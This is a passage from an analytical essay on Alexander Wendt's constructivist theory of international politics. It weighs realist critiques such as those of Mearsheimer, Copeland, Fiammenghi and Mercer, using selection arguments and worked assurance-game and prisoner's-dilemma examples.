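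Wendt's real-world example of a third-degree norm is again that the United States has not conquered the Bahamas. The obvious explanation is self-interest, because an invasion would damage the American reputation and the United States already gets most of what it could want through trade. Wendt doubts that American officials have ever made this calculation. He also argues that whether conquest is worthwhile depends partly on what a state values, since the United States was once willing to accept the losses involved in conquering Native Americans. His first objection is weaker than it looks, because officials may never have made the calculation if its answer was obvious. A better test would be a case in which conquest became easy and profitable and the stronger state still held back.

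Unequal power makes the degrees harder to tell apart. The Bahamas does not attack the United States either, but it is far weaker, so we can't infer its beliefs from its restraint. Suganami (2002), in *On Wendt's philosophy*, finds Wendt's account of changing identities plausible but is troubled that it largely leaves out unequal power and cultural diversity.

### Shared ideas can produce war

Wendt argues that states can share many ideas and still be enemies. Bull, by contrast, assumed that states cooperate more as they come to share more ideas, and so treated the growth of shared knowledge as the step from a system to a society. Enemies in a Hobbesian culture all know that they are dealing with other states that are out to destroy or enslave them, and they know how to make threats, wage war and arrange a surrender. A white flag, for example, works only if both armies know what it means.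 The norms they share may also present war as glorious.

Wendt contrasts this with violence between peoples who share nothing. When the Mongols reached medieval Europe, each side had ideas about the other, but they shared none. Wendt argues that killing of this kind is closer to the slaughter of animals than to war, because a war requires both sides to understand it as one. This is partly a matter of definition, but it does mean that neither frequent wars nor peace is evidence of whether material forces rule world politics.

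A realist could object, as Wendt does about balancing, that a theory of culture can accommodate any amount of war or peace. Wendt's theory avoids this objection only if someone can identify a culture, and how deeply states hold it, before seeing what they do next.

### Needing an enemy

Wendt argues that the cell in which states believe in enmity for its own sake is possible, even though enemies try to destroy each other and a state that succeeded would have no enemy left. Wanting to conquer a state is different from wanting it as an enemy, and victory satisfies only the first wish. But states can come to want an enemy only under a material condition, which is that neither can easily destroy the other, either because their power is balanced or because their weapons are inadequate. A state that could easily destroy its enemy would do so, since that is how states survive among enemies. When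 neither can, the struggle may last long enough for each state to build its identity around it. Wendt calls this mutual need for an enemy adversary symbiosis and describes three ways it may arise.

Arms races create groups that profit from them. Some scholars have suggested that the American and Soviet militaries shared an interest in prolonging the Cold War. Each benefited most when the other looked like a mortal threat, so each had a reason to exaggerate the danger and to act in ways that made it real. A sceptic could explain the exaggeration by domestic politics alone, since an arms lobby gains from a frightening enemy whatever that enemy believes. Wendt's argument depends more on the provocative actions, through which each side encouraged the other to keep acting as an enemy.

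An enemy can also hold a society together. David Campbell argued that American leaders periodically invent or inflate foreign threats to distinguish "us" from "them", and that the state's existence as a distinct group depends on this. Jonathan Mercer drew on psychology to argue that people compare their own country favourably with others to raise their self-esteem. Wendt adds that if states share the understanding that they treat one another as enemies, they may come to value enmity because it raises their self-esteem.

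The remaining mechanism, which Wendt proposes tentatively, is projective identification, an idea he takes from the psychoanalyst Melanie Klein. People who cannot control feelings such as rage or self-hatred attribute them to someone else, press that person to act them out, and then attack the feelings by attacking the person. Howard Stein thought Americans had treated the Soviet Union this way, as if it were an unruly part of themselves. Wendt admits that the idea is hard to apply to states and to test, and it deserves much less weight than the other two.

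Many of these examples come from the Cold War, which fits his material condition only loosely. By the late 1960s each superpower could have destroyed the other within hours, but would have been destroyed in return. So the condition has to mean that neither side can destroy the other without suffering unbearable damage itself. A realist will point out that on this account the balance of weapons kept the enmity from ending in conquest, and that without that balance a culture would have had no time to take hold.

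### Change is hard

Wendt argues that cultures can be hard for states to change even though states made them. A Hobbesian system held in place only by fear may end once the fear is removed. But many people will resist losing an enemy if officers' careers, leaders' authority and a people's idea of itself all depend on having one. Realists, who think shared ideas have little hold on states, should therefore expect cultures to change easily. In peaceful cultures, likewise, friendship based on conviction should outlast friendship based on calculation, but it is also harder to create. Wendt thinks that states generally hold a culture more deeply the longer they live in it, so time may only entrench a bad one.

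The end of the Cold War is hard for this argument to explain. If the Soviet Union had deeply needed an enemy, Gorbachev should not have been able to give one up within a few years. Either Soviet leaders had followed the norms of enmity mostly out of fear or calculation, or the crisis at home was severe enough to break even a deep attachment to them. Wendt's theory allows for both explanations, since he accepts that a severe shock can overturn a culture, but it does not specify in advance how severe the shock must be.

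### Five hundred British weapons and five North Korean ones

In *Constructing International Politics* (1995), a reply to the realist John Mearsheimer, Wendt sharpened his earlier comparison of British and Soviet missiles. He argued that five hundred British nuclear weapons are less threatening to the United States than five North Korean ones because Britain is a friend and North Korea is not, so threat does not depend on weapons alone. The comparison was partly hypothetical, since North Korea did not test a nuclear weapon until 2006.

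Wendt expected that neorealists would probably agree about the two countries. The example is still a problem for their theory, because Waltz's definition of structure leaves out which states are friends. Realists who, like Stephen Walt, already count a state's intentions as part of the threat can accept the comparison and still doubt that the intentions come from a culture. American officials might fear North Korea because of what they know about its government, and that fear would not depend on any belief that the United States and North Korea share.

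Weapons still matter. A hostile North Korea with no nuclear weapons would worry the United States less than one with five, and however hostile it was, it could not destroy an American city without the means to do so. Wendt accepts that weapons determine what states can do to each other, and that beliefs and the interests that follow from them make some of those possibilities much more likely than others. He also allows that some situations may be like a hotel fire, in which everyone runs for the exit whatever they believe. He thinks such situations are rare in world politics, and that we should therefore ask what states believe about one another before asking what weapons they have.

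## When do shared ideas weaken selection among states, and when do they strengthen it?

If anarchy does not require states to be hostile, constructivists need another explanation for why hostility has been common among them for most of recorded history. The realist John Mearsheimer pressed them for one in the mid-1990s, and Wendt answers in chapter 7 of his 1999 book. He thinks selection among states probably helped to make early systems hostile, which a realist could accept. But he disagrees with Waltz about how strong selection is today, because he thinks its strength depends on the institutions that states share, above all on whether they recognize one another's sovereignty.

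### How a few aggressive states change the rest

Aggressiveness spreads by what Wendt calls natural selection if aggressive states outlast the others, whether or not strong states set out to destroy weak ones.

The argument works only if states can differ in selfishness, so Wendt treats it as a way of dealing with others that a state may or may not adopt. Because domestic politics varies, a few states in a new system will happen to become aggressive. No institution stops them from taking land and people from neighbours that compete less hard. Some of these neighbours disappear, and the population gradually becomes as selfish as its most selfish members. Wendt sums this up as "one bad apple spoils the barrel". In 1992 he had stressed that the harm a predator does depends on when it appears. Here he supposes that predators appear early, before states have had time to build trust, and he calls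 the realist explanation a good one for that period.

As evidence, Wendt cites an estimate by the anthropologist Robert Carneiro that the world had 600,000 independent political units in 1000 BC and about 200 at the end of the twentieth century. Wendt infers that many of the missing units were worse at power politics than their neighbours. In his 2005 lecture *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, Carneiro put the peak at about half a million units around 1500 BC and counted 193 in his own day. On either count, the number halved about every three centuries. Units disappeared faster than that, because villages kept splitting into new ones while larger units absorbed the old ones.

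Most of these units were villages, and their disappearance is mainly evidence of larger units replacing villages, whereas Wendt wants to explain how enmity spread among states. The estimate is good evidence that many independent communities once disappeared, but much weaker evidence about the survivors' attitudes.

Carneiro also gives a reason to think that selection varied in strength before there were any institutions to restrain it. On his account, whether a defeated community survived depended largely on whether it could move elsewhere. Villages fought each other both in Amazonia and on the coast of Peru. In Amazonia a defeated village could farm just as well in another part of the forest. The Peruvian villages lay in narrow valleys between desert, mountains and sea, so once the good land was full, the losers had to stay and submit. Over time villages merged into chiefdoms and chiefdoms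 into kingdoms. The Kuikuru, whom Carneiro studied in Brazil, farmed more productively than the Inca, yet they lived in a single independent village of about 145 people while the Inca ruled some ten million.

A community can also stop being independent without losing a war. Barry (2012), in *Political Integration without Warfare*, agrees with Carneiro that conquest or the threat of it usually brings villages under one government, but adds that independent communities sometimes unite because a nearby power threatens them. The number of communities then falls, even though their members may have responded to the danger very well.

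### When survival becomes easy

Elimination can shape a population of states only where survival is difficult, because where it is easy, badly run states last about as long as well-run ones. Wendt credits this point, which limits the realist argument, to McKeown (1986) in *The limitations of “structural” theories of commercial policy*.

If, to use invented numbers, a state badly adapted to competition had a 5% chance of being eliminated each year, half of such states would be gone in about 14 years. If the chance were 0.1%, that would take about 690 years, and few governments, borders or military technologies stay the same for that long.

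Selection also requires some types of state to face a higher risk of elimination than others. If every state had a 5% chance of elimination, many would disappear, but the proportions of each type would stay about the same. Suppose a system starts with 100 badly adapted states and 100 well-adapted ones, and the badly adapted states face five times the yearly risk. With risks of 5% and 1%, about 8 badly adapted states and 61 well-adapted ones remain after fifty years. With risks of 0.1% and 0.02%, about 95 and 99 remain. The badly adapted states have the same relative disadvantage in both cases, but it would be hard to notice in the second.

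Wendt thinks modern states live in something like the second case. He dates the change to the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. He says the death rate among states in the European system fell dramatically after that, although wars continued and power remained very unequal. Even Germany and Japan, which brought ruin on themselves in the Second World War, came back as states. Realists can reply that states are harder to destroy than people. Wendt grants that this is partly right, but argues that it does not explain why weak states survive among strong ones, or why modern states survive more often than earlier ones did. He attributes both to sovereignty, since states that recognize each other's right to exist limit their own aggression. The date is open to challenge, because Poland's neighbours recognized it as a state and still divided it among themselves in the eighteenth century.

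Selection may also continue when no state dies. Neorealists mainly want to explain how great powers behave, and *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection* argues that the traits that help a state survive need not be the ones that help it become and remain a great power. The article concludes that, on Waltz's own logic, great powers will tend to seek influence rather than security. This gives realists an answer to McKeown's point. Even if sovereignty kept every state alive, ambitious states might still rise in rank while cautious ones fell, and the ambitious states would then set the terms for the rest.

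Sovereignty can even strengthen selection against political organizations that aren't sovereign states. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional Selection in International Relations*, asked why sovereign territorial states had displaced city-states and leagues of trading cities in Europe by about 1650. Part of his answer is that sovereign rulers were more efficient, since they could stop their subjects from shirking, standardize coins and weights, and fight wars more effectively. But these rulers also preferred to deal with other sovereign rulers, because a king could commit his subjects to a treaty and everyone knew where his authority ended, while it was often unclear whether a league's envoy spoke for all its cities. People and towns in other kinds of organization then joined sovereign states or copied them. Competition alone might eventually have ruined the leagues, but a shared idea of who counted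 as a proper treaty partner made their position worse.

### Copying the successful

States that survive can still change through cultural selection, in which they imitate other states or learn from how other states treat them. Wendt compares this to Lamarck's theory of evolution, in which organisms pass on traits they acquire during their lives.

Imitation, for Wendt, means adopting the self-image of a state that seems successful. It can spread enmity much faster than elimination can. If the peaceful states are the badly adapted ones in the invented system, each has a 5% yearly risk of elimination, and elimination alone takes about 14 years to halve their number. If a fifth of the remaining peaceful governments decided each year that only ruthless states are safe, imitation alone would halve the number in about three years, without eliminating any state. A few conspicuous conquests might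 be enough to persuade a hundred governments of this.

So a low death rate among states doesn't prevent enmity from spreading, because governments can copy each other even when few states die. Restraint can also spread in a few years if governments come to think that restrained states do well. Governments copy weapons and military organization too, but they can do that without coming to see anyone as an enemy.

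Shared ideas define what counts as success. Wendt distinguishes material success (gaining wealth or power) from success in status (gaining prestige), and standards for both vary. Many people in medieval Europe thought a virtuous, God-fearing life was more important than money and looked down on people who made money. Conquest once brought states glory, but a state that attempts it now becomes a pariah.

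Suppose one king conquers a province but loses half his army and most of his treasury, while another stays at home, digs canals and doubles his revenue. If the neighbouring courts admire conquest, young princes will copy the first king, and war will spread even though it made him weaker. If they admire prosperity, the princes will dig canals. Each king's army and revenue are the same in both cases, so which policy spreads depends on the neighbours' ideas about success. Admiration for conquest makes competition more violent than survival requires.

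Shared ideas have less room to vary where survival is difficult, because a standard that ruins the states that follow it will disappear with them. Wendt accepts that cultural traits must, in the end, be compatible with survival. Where survival is easy, states can be generous at little risk, but they can also hold on to wasteful and warlike ideas that would have hurt them in a harsher system.

The sociologist John Meyer and his colleagues found that states grew rapidly more alike in form in the late twentieth century, although no state needed the common form to survive. This supports Wendt's view that states can become alike through imitation, without those that differ being eliminated. It is weaker evidence for his further claim that imitation changes how states see themselves, since a government may set up a ministry because foreign donors expect one.

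### Learning to be an enemy

Wendt pays more attention to social learning, in which states change because of how others treat them, as Ego and Alter did. He borrows the political scientist Joseph Nye's distinction between simple learning, in which a state only pursues the same aims more effectively, and complex learning, which also changes its aims and its idea of itself. Two states can learn to be enemies within a few years and both survive.

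In the process, each side becomes better at seeing itself as the other does. Wendt distinguishes this from sympathy. A general who can predict how the enemy will interpret a troop movement may use that understanding to plan an ambush.

A game theorist could explain much of the enmity as simple learning, in which each state always wanted to be safe and has discovered that the other is dangerous. Wendt replies that we have to investigate each case to find out whether the states' aims have also changed. He also says he does not know whether elimination or cultural selection did more to make states selfish in the distant past. These questions may not matter much to a realist who only wants to predict hostility, but they are very important to anyone who wants to end it, because states that learned to be enemies could perhaps learn to be something else.

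### Four conditions for friendship

Wendt starts from a Lockean system, in which states are rivals, and names four conditions that could help them become friends. Interdependence, common fate and homogeneity each give states a reason to identify with one another. Self-restraint gives them no such reason, but Wendt thinks friendship requires it along with at least one of the other three, and becomes more likely as more of those three are present.

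**Interdependence.** States are interdependent when what each one gets depends on what the others choose. Enemies can be interdependent too, so interdependence is only a starting point for cooperation. In Axelrod's repeated game, selfish players learned to cooperate although they could not talk and never changed what they wanted. Wendt points out that governments can talk and can change what they want. They can describe a problem as shared and discuss what "we" should do about it, which may create some trust before anyone has taken a risk. Wendt had already expected long cooperation to change what states want, and such talk can speed up that change.

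Wendt expects the most from pairs of states that matter greatly to each other's security, such as France and Germany or India and Pakistan, because other states may follow their example. France and Germany have become friends, but India and Pakistan have not, even though their security depends on each other at least as much. This fits his view that interdependence is not enough by itself.

States share a **common fate** when the survival or welfare of each depends on what happens to the group. The cause is usually an outside threat, which may be another state, as Nazi Germany was for much of Europe, or a material danger such as nuclear war. The states may have had no previous dealings with each other, so someone may have to persuade them that they are in the same position. In the early nineteenth century, the Native American leader Tecumseh travelled through the Ohio River basin trying to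 convince different peoples that white settlement threatened them all and that they should unite against it.

Common fate often produces only an alliance. France and Russia joined forces against Germany in the 1890s, but each might have left if the danger had passed. Wendt thinks longer cooperation can create a deeper bond, as it may have in NATO. He finds support in the theory of group selection, whose proponents argue that groups of altruists will outcompete groups of egoists because altruists work together more easily.

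Wendt acknowledges a difficulty with the theory. Competition between leagues favours states that help each other, but within a league it favours those that let others do the fighting. Suppose that two leagues of five states each go to war. All five members of the first send half their army to the common defence, while only three members of the second do. The first league will probably win, but the two states in the second that kept their troops at home now have stronger armies than the three that fought.

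Homogeneity means that states are alike in their basic form or type of government. Wendt argues that this likeness removes some causes of conflict and makes it easier for states to see each other as members of one group. But states that become alike may exaggerate their remaining differences. They also have less to offer each other, since a division of labour depends on difference. Wendt admits that the historical evidence is poor. European monarchies resembled each other closely and fought for centuries. They acted together in the Concert of Europe, the great powers' arrangement for managing the continent after Napoleon, only when they all feared revolution at home. Arab states share a language and, for the most part, a religion, but have shown little unity. Homogeneity seems to support the other conditions more than it causes friendship by itself.

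**Self-restraint.** Interdependence and common fate draw states closer, but a state that relies on others gives them more ways to harm it. This creates what Wendt calls the fear of being engulfed. In an anarchy no police force can calm that fear, so states need to believe that others will hold back voluntarily. In the league example, helping is much less dangerous for the three states that fought if they can be sure that the other two will never use their stronger armies against them. Self-restraint therefore weakens the selection within a group that would otherwise work against its most helpful members.

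Self-restraint alone cannot create friendship, because states that leave each other in peace may still be indifferent. It may even discourage them from helping each other, since a government that respects another's independence has a reason to stay out of its affairs.

Fear of war may reassure a state that another will restrain itself. If defence is much easier than attack, or if both sides have nuclear weapons that neither dares to use, war is unattractive whatever anyone believes. Wendt thinks this can help trust to begin, but each side still worries that the other will find a way round these obstacles. He describes three ways states could gain more lasting confidence in each other's restraint.

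States can come to trust each other by keeping the rules for many years and seeing that nobody complains about them or looks for excuses to break them. Domestic politics can build trust faster. Democracies tend to settle disputes with one another peacefully, as they do disputes at home, so another democracy may trust them almost at once. The third way is self-binding, in which a state makes a unilateral sacrifice, as Gorbachev did. Wendt's other examples include Ukraine's decision to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory.

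The Ukrainian example looks worse now, because Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded on a much larger scale in 2022. Wendt had written that self-binding makes sense only for a state that doesn't expect to suffer badly from it, so the case does not contradict him. But it shows how much a state can suffer when that expectation is wrong, and other governments can learn from it without being invaded themselves.

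Wendt says that a Lockean system of 200 states will not become Kantian just because two members have become friends, unless perhaps those two are the only superpowers. He leaves open how many states would have to become friends. He also says little about what causes interdependence or self-restraint to increase, and describes his account as one part of a longer causal chain.

### Do norms lower selection, or does low selection permit norms?

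Wendt himself considers one charge of circularity, that his account uses friendly behaviour to explain friendship and friendship to explain friendly behaviour. He thinks the circle is harmless because it starts with what states do. A state can start helping a rival for selfish reasons and become its friend by continuing to help.

A more serious problem is that states may need to be fairly safe before they can follow the norms of sovereignty that Wendt says keep weak states alive. Suppose a state must show restraint for twenty years to win a neighbour's trust. It has about a 36% chance of lasting that long if its yearly risk of elimination is 5%, and a 98% chance if the risk is 0.1%. So perhaps states first became safer for some other reason, and the norms took hold because following them was no longer so dangerous.

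The four conditions don't answer the question, because Wendt applies them to states that already recognize each other's sovereignty. He warns that his model may be less useful for explaining the change from enemies to rivals, where elimination matters more. But a critic would most want him to explain this change, because the norms would have had to spread while selection was working against them.

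Elsewhere in the book he suggests how it might have happened. The high death rate among enemies gives states an incentive to create a culture in which they recognize each other's right to exist. Continuing violence among rivals gives them an incentive to go further, especially as weapons improve. On this account, strong selection comes first, states adopt norms in response, and selection then weakens. But every state in a Hobbesian system would prefer the others to disarm first, so states may not escape the system even though they have an incentive to.

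Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, gives material causes a larger role. He argues that anarchy tends to make military technology and war ever more destructive, while individuals and states struggle for recognition from one another. He thinks these pressures together lead from a system of states to a society of states, then to a world society, collective security and finally a world state, which he guesses will emerge within a century. Few scholars would go that far, but his argument suggests how even states that begin as enemies could be pushed towards restraint, partly because war becomes more destructive.

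Respect for borders and the survival of states can strengthen each other over time, so the argument need not be circular. When fewer states die, respecting borders becomes safer, so more states do it and even fewer die. Something else could start the process, such as exhaustion after a long war, or a great power that protects a small state to keep a rival out. It is harder to tell how much of the low death rate is due to norms of respecting borders, because states safe enough to adopt them would probably have survived fairly well anyway.

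Comparing weak states that others recognized with weak states that they did not favours Wendt. In the late nineteenth century, European powers conquered most of Africa, while Belgium and other small European states survived. The comparison is not decisive, because Belgium had several powerful neighbours, each of which wanted to keep it out of the others' hands, whereas most African states had no such protection and faced armies with far better weapons. If norms of recognition protected weak states, conquest should also have eliminated fewer states once they recognized each other, even where it remained easy and profitable.

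Wendt argues that once states have gained a right to exist, they will fight hard to keep it, so the system should not slide back from rivalry to enmity without a severe shock, such as an invasion from outside or a revolution within member states. He compares this to the right to vote, which, as the political theorist Robert Goodin observed, governments have almost never taken away from a particular group after granting it. There is at least one large exception in the American South, where Black men gained the vote after the Civil War. By the early twentieth century, the southern states had taken it away from most of them because the federal government had stopped protecting it. Weak states similarly depend on strong ones. If the strong stop defending the right to exist, conquest becomes less risky, more states disappear, and those that remain have less reason to restrain themselves.

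## Can a peaceful culture survive aggressive states and doubt about intentions?

Realists doubt that states can ever be sure enough of one another to stop competing, however friendly they have become. In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) argued against Western governments that hoped to keep the peace after the Cold War through bodies such as NATO and the European Community. He thought such institutions mostly reflected the distribution of power and had little independent effect on what states do.

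Mearsheimer starts from five assumptions. There is no government above states. Every state has some ability to attack others, since people without weapons could still use their hands and feet. No state can be certain of another's intentions. States want above all to survive, and they think strategically about how to do it. He claims that the five assumptions together give states reason to compete, not that any one of them does so alone. The assumption about intentions is the biggest problem for Wendt's argument. A government may be right that its neighbour is peaceful and still not know whether it will stay peaceful, because intentions can be "benign one day and malign the next".

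Wendt had argued that Waltz can explain conflict only by implicitly assuming that some states are revisionist. In *The Constructivist Challenge to Structural Realism*, a critique of Wendt's book, Copeland (2000) answers that two states that want only security may still fight because neither can tell what the other wants. The essay reappeared in *Constructivism and International Relations* (2005), a collection of critiques of Wendt edited by Stefano Guzzini and Anna Leander.

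States also have reasons to deceive each other, and Copeland thinks Wendt ignores this. A weak but aggressive state will behave well until it is strong. In terms of Wendt's degrees of internalization, Upland's neighbours could not tell from thirty quiet years whether it respected Lowland's rights or was only waiting for the naval power to leave.

Copeland also argues from domestic politics, which Wendt set aside to isolate what states do to each other. If a revolution or an election can change a state's aims regardless of what its neighbours have done, diplomacy gives those neighbours only limited control over what it will want in ten years. Copeland concludes that prudent leaders must worry about any decline in their own power, because the other side may turn aggressive once it is ahead.

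Wendt had answered Mearsheimer in 1995, accepting all five assumptions but denying that competition follows from them. He points out that he can't be certain of walking safely to class either. "Possibility is not probability," he writes. A government needs to know how likely an attack is, and the other state's past behavior gives it some evidence. Wendt also doubts that a balance of arms explains the peace between Norway and Sweden, or between Nigeria and Benin.

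This is a good answer to the claim that uncertainty alone makes states compete. But a small risk may still be too large if a mistake would be disastrous, and Wendt's example of walking to class doesn't help us decide when it is.

### How much trust is enough?

Game theorists use the assurance game to model two parties that do best if both cooperate, but that each fear cooperating alone. Suppose two states must each choose to arm or hold back without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one state's score for each pair of choices, and the other state's scores are symmetric.

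| | The other state holds back | The other state arms |
|---|---|---|
| **This state holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **This state arms** | 3 | 2 |

In this game, a state that is sure the other will hold back does better by holding back too, with a payoff of 4 rather than 3. If it is sure the other will arm, it does better by arming, with a payoff of 2 rather than 0. Mutual restraint and mutual arming can therefore both last, and which occurs depends on what each state expects. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does.

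Let *p* be the probability that the other state holds back. On average, holding back is worth 4*p* and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, so holding back is better only if *p* is above 2/3. Even if neither state wants anything the other has, a state will hold back if it is 70% confident that its neighbour will, but will arm if it is only 60% confident.

If a state caught unarmed would lose its independence rather than just a border district, we can score that outcome as −6 instead of 0. Holding back is then worth 4*p* − 6(1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 6, which is better than arming only if *p* is above 8/9. A state that is 80% confident its neighbour will hold back would therefore hold back in the first case and arm in the second, with the same view of its neighbour in both. If the payoff for being exploited is −97, the state needs to be more than 99% confident before holding back is the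 better choice.

This considerably strengthens Mearsheimer's and Copeland's arguments. How much trust a state needs depends on how badly the other state could hurt it, which depends largely on weapons and geography. Wendt's remark about probability is correct, but a probability of 85% may be enough for one state and far too low for another.

The game also supports Wendt on two points. First, the required confidence never reaches 100%, however large the loss, so a lack of complete certainty does not by itself force a state to arm. Second, the scores don't determine *p*, which each state has to estimate from what it knows about the other. The scores themselves also rest on an assumption about what states want. A state that wanted its neighbour's land might score 5 for arming against a neighbour that held back, and it would then arm whatever it expected the neighbour to do.

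Peaceful states can also frighten each other into arming. Suppose everyone knows that 90% of states are peaceful and that the rest always arm. If being exploited has a payoff of −6, 90% is just enough for peaceful states to hold back, provided they all do. But if 5% of the peaceful states arm out of nervousness, the chance that any given state will hold back falls to 85.5%, so every peaceful state should arm. Copeland is right that states seeking only security can end up arming against each other. Wendt would add that their expectations of each other led them to do so, since the proportion of aggressive states never changed.

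Deception makes friendly conduct less informative, but a state can still learn from a gesture that an aggressor would be reluctant to make. Suppose a government thinks there is a 60% chance that its neighbour is peaceful, and the neighbour then dismantles half its tanks. In the neighbour's position, 80% of peaceful states would do this, but only 20% of aggressive ones. By Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the government's confidence should rise to about 86%. That is enough for the government to hold back if being exploited scores 0, but not if it scores −6. A second, equally informative sacrifice would raise its confidence to 96%. This is the best reply to Copeland on deception, and it explains why Wendt insists that self-binding must involve real sacrifice.

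His argument about the future is harder to answer. Suppose a neighbour is certainly peaceful today, but each year there is a 3% chance that a coup or an election will make it permanently aggressive. If this state needs three years to rearm, it must consider what the neighbour will be like then, and there is a 91% chance that it will still be peaceful. If rearming takes four years, the chance is 88.5%, slightly below 8/9, so a state that could lose its independence should start arming now. With the milder loss, it could wait unless rearming took fourteen years or more.

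Leaders therefore have good reason to watch trends in power, as Copeland says, when a state that falls behind would take a long time to catch up. They have the most reason to do so if a rival might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all other states. Some people expect AI to provide such a lead.

Wendt can reply that the 3% is not fixed. If a neighbour's parties, courts and army have all come to think that attacking this state would be wrong, the yearly chance that the neighbour turns aggressive might be 0.5%, and the chance that it is still peaceful after four years would be 98%. But the yearly chance never falls to zero, and Wendt doesn't claim that it does. He agreed with Mearsheimer that Soviet nuclear weapons had given Gorbachev a margin of safety, and he thought another leader might have responded to Soviet decline more aggressively. In the game, the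 arsenal reduced the harm the Soviet Union would suffer if it were exploited, so Gorbachev could risk cooperating with less trust in the West.

### When only some states are peaceful

Fiammenghi's objection would hold even if every state knew the others' intentions for certain. It relies on a condition he finds in Waltz, that a system stays competitive unless nearly all its members are permanently peaceful.

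Fiammenghi thinks Wendt avoids this point by comparing systems in which all states are alike. An anarchy of status quo states is obviously calmer than one of revisionist states, and an anarchy of pacifist states is calmer still. But a uniform system is only a logical possibility, and Wendt would have to show that shared norms can produce one. Fiammenghi also finds it hard to believe that Waltz, who had served in the Second World War, based his theory on the assumption that states are naturally cautious.

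Wendt can answer, as he did about predators, that the harm an aggressor does depends on whether the other states already trust each other. Suppose one of six states is aggressive. The six form fifteen pairs, five of which include the aggressor. Those five relations will be tense whatever anyone believes. In the other ten, the states may also arm against each other, or they may pool their forces. Both outcomes count as competition under Waltz's condition, because the peaceful states need armies either way, but the two outcomes are very different. Fiammenghi has shown that one aggressor is enough to keep the others armed, but not that it makes them enemies of each other. However, Copeland's doubts about the future apply to the ten peaceful pairs too.

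Fiammenghi's stronger objection rests on a distinction between two meanings of culture. Human culture in general is the ability of people everywhere to recognize each other as people, guess what others are thinking and form ideas that both sides hold. A common culture also requires people to agree on how they ought to behave. Fiammenghi argues that Wendt proves that states share ideas in the general sense, which no realist denies, and then writes as if he had proved that they share norms. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, each feared the other and knew that the other was afraid, but it doesn't follow that they accepted the same rules.

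The encounter between the Spaniards and the peoples of the Americas tests the distinction. Wendt compared violence between peoples who share no ideas to the slaughter of animals. Fiammenghi points out that Hedley Bull, from whom Wendt took some of his examples, said that the two sides negotiated and made agreements. Bull thought they lacked common rules and institutions, which is a much weaker claim than that they shared no ideas.

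Wendt and Fiammenghi disagree about war for the same reason. Wendt cites the philosopher John Searle for the view that something is a war only if people think it is one, and takes this to mean people on both sides. Fiammenghi thinks Searle meant the people within each side, who need a common purpose to fight together. Fiammenghi's reading seems more natural, because soldiers may all believe they are at war even when they burn a town whose inhabitants have never heard of their country.

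A defender of Wendt can answer that a state can share a norm without approving of it. At the first degree of internalization, a state behaves as an enemy only because others force it to. Fiammenghi acknowledges these degrees but objects that Wendt still places every state under the same norm, when real states follow different and conflicting ones. The defence also weakens Wendt's case against realism, because if a state shares the norms of enmity merely by expecting attack and preparing for it, a realist can accept Wendt's whole account of Hobbesian culture as a description of fear.

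Fiammenghi accepts that long-term cooperation probably requires shared norms, but holds that conflict does not. If he is right, ideas explain more about friendship between states than about enmity. This is close to a view of Bull's that Wendt set out to correct, and I doubt many realists would find it threatening. Fiammenghi also argues that European history since 1648 does not fit Wendt's three cultures.

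### Groups that favour their own

Jonathan Mercer agreed with constructivists in 1995 that psychology and identity matter, but he reached a realist conclusion. He used research on groups to argue that states will compete even without a hostile culture or a history of conflict.

The research began as a challenge to an older theory, which held that groups dislike each other because their interests clash, and that people's attachment to their own group is mostly a by-product of the conflict. Tajfel and Turner (1979) argued that psychologists had neglected this attachment and what it might do by itself. In the best-known experiments, researchers divided schoolboys into two groups on trivial grounds, such as which of two painters they preferred. The boys did not know who else was in their group. Each boy then divided small rewards between an anonymous member of his own group and one of the other,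 and could not gain anything himself. The boys tended to favour their own group, and they often gave it less than they could have in order to keep it further ahead of the other.

Mercer reasoned that if people favour their own group even when an experimenter has just invented it, they will certainly favour a country with a flag, a language and a history of wars. Ego and Alter would then favour themselves before either had made a gesture. Mercer thought competition between states could take cooperative as well as coercive forms, so he did not claim that they must fight.

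Wendt called this a good argument in 1995 and later conceded, because of the same bias, that new systems lean towards self-help. The experiments are consistent with his reply that bias is not aggression. The boys were handing out rewards, so their choices are little evidence of whether they would have hurt the other group.

In *Ingroup love or outgroup hate*, Brewer defends the same distinction within psychology. The sociologist William Graham Sumner wrote in 1906 that loyalty inside a group and hatred of outsiders grow together, because the demands of war keep the peace at home. Brewer observes that most later researchers took this link for granted. She argues that people can be attached to their own group without being hostile to others, and that something else has to turn attachment into hostility.

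Yet bias can do harm even without hostility. Suppose each state in the assurance game wants to be ahead, so it subtracts half of the other's score from its own. Mutual restraint is now worth 2 to each, because each subtracts 2 from its 4. Arming against a state that holds back is still worth 3, since the other scores 0. Each state would now arm even if it were certain that the other would hold back, so trust could not help. This happens whenever a state subtracts more than a quarter of the other's score. With a milder bias, mutual restraint remains possible.

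So the strength of the bias among governments matters, and experiments with schoolboys can't measure it. A boy dividing points lacks a finance minister's reasons to care about the absolute benefits of a trade agreement. Mercer's evidence supports Waltz's assumption that states are self-regarding much more strongly than it supports the claim that they live in a Hobbesian world.

### Can cooperators survive among aggressors?

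Wendt's argument about bad apples suggests that even a few aggressive states could ruin a peaceful system. Biologists would call this invasion, which need not involve military force. A new trait invades a population if the individuals that have it do better than the residents. Cooperation might also invade a hostile system, starting with a few states.

Cederman (2001), in *Modeling the Democratic Peace as a Kantian Selection Process*, explored this question with a computer simulation of the democratic peace, the observation that democracies rarely, if ever, go to war with each other. Most scholars had treated the democratic peace as a constant law about states. Cederman followed Kant and treated it as a process that results from the actions of many separate states and unfolds over time and across territory.

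Cederman gave the simulated democracies three ways of gaining an advantage. They could use a "tag", a visible sign such as their form of government, to pick out like-minded states to cooperate with. They could ally with other democracies to defend what they had gained from cooperating. And they could practise collective security, which added to the alliances' protection. With these mechanisms, he could "grow" cooperation without putting a government above the states.

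Axelrod's repeated prisoner's dilemma helps explain why it matters whom cooperators meet. As before, each state scores 3 if both comply and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. If there is always a 90% chance of another round, two states that play tit-for-tat can expect 30 points each over the whole series, and two that always cheat can expect 10 each. A tit-for-tat state that meets one that always cheats scores 0 in the first round and can expect 9 points in total, while the cheater can expect 14.

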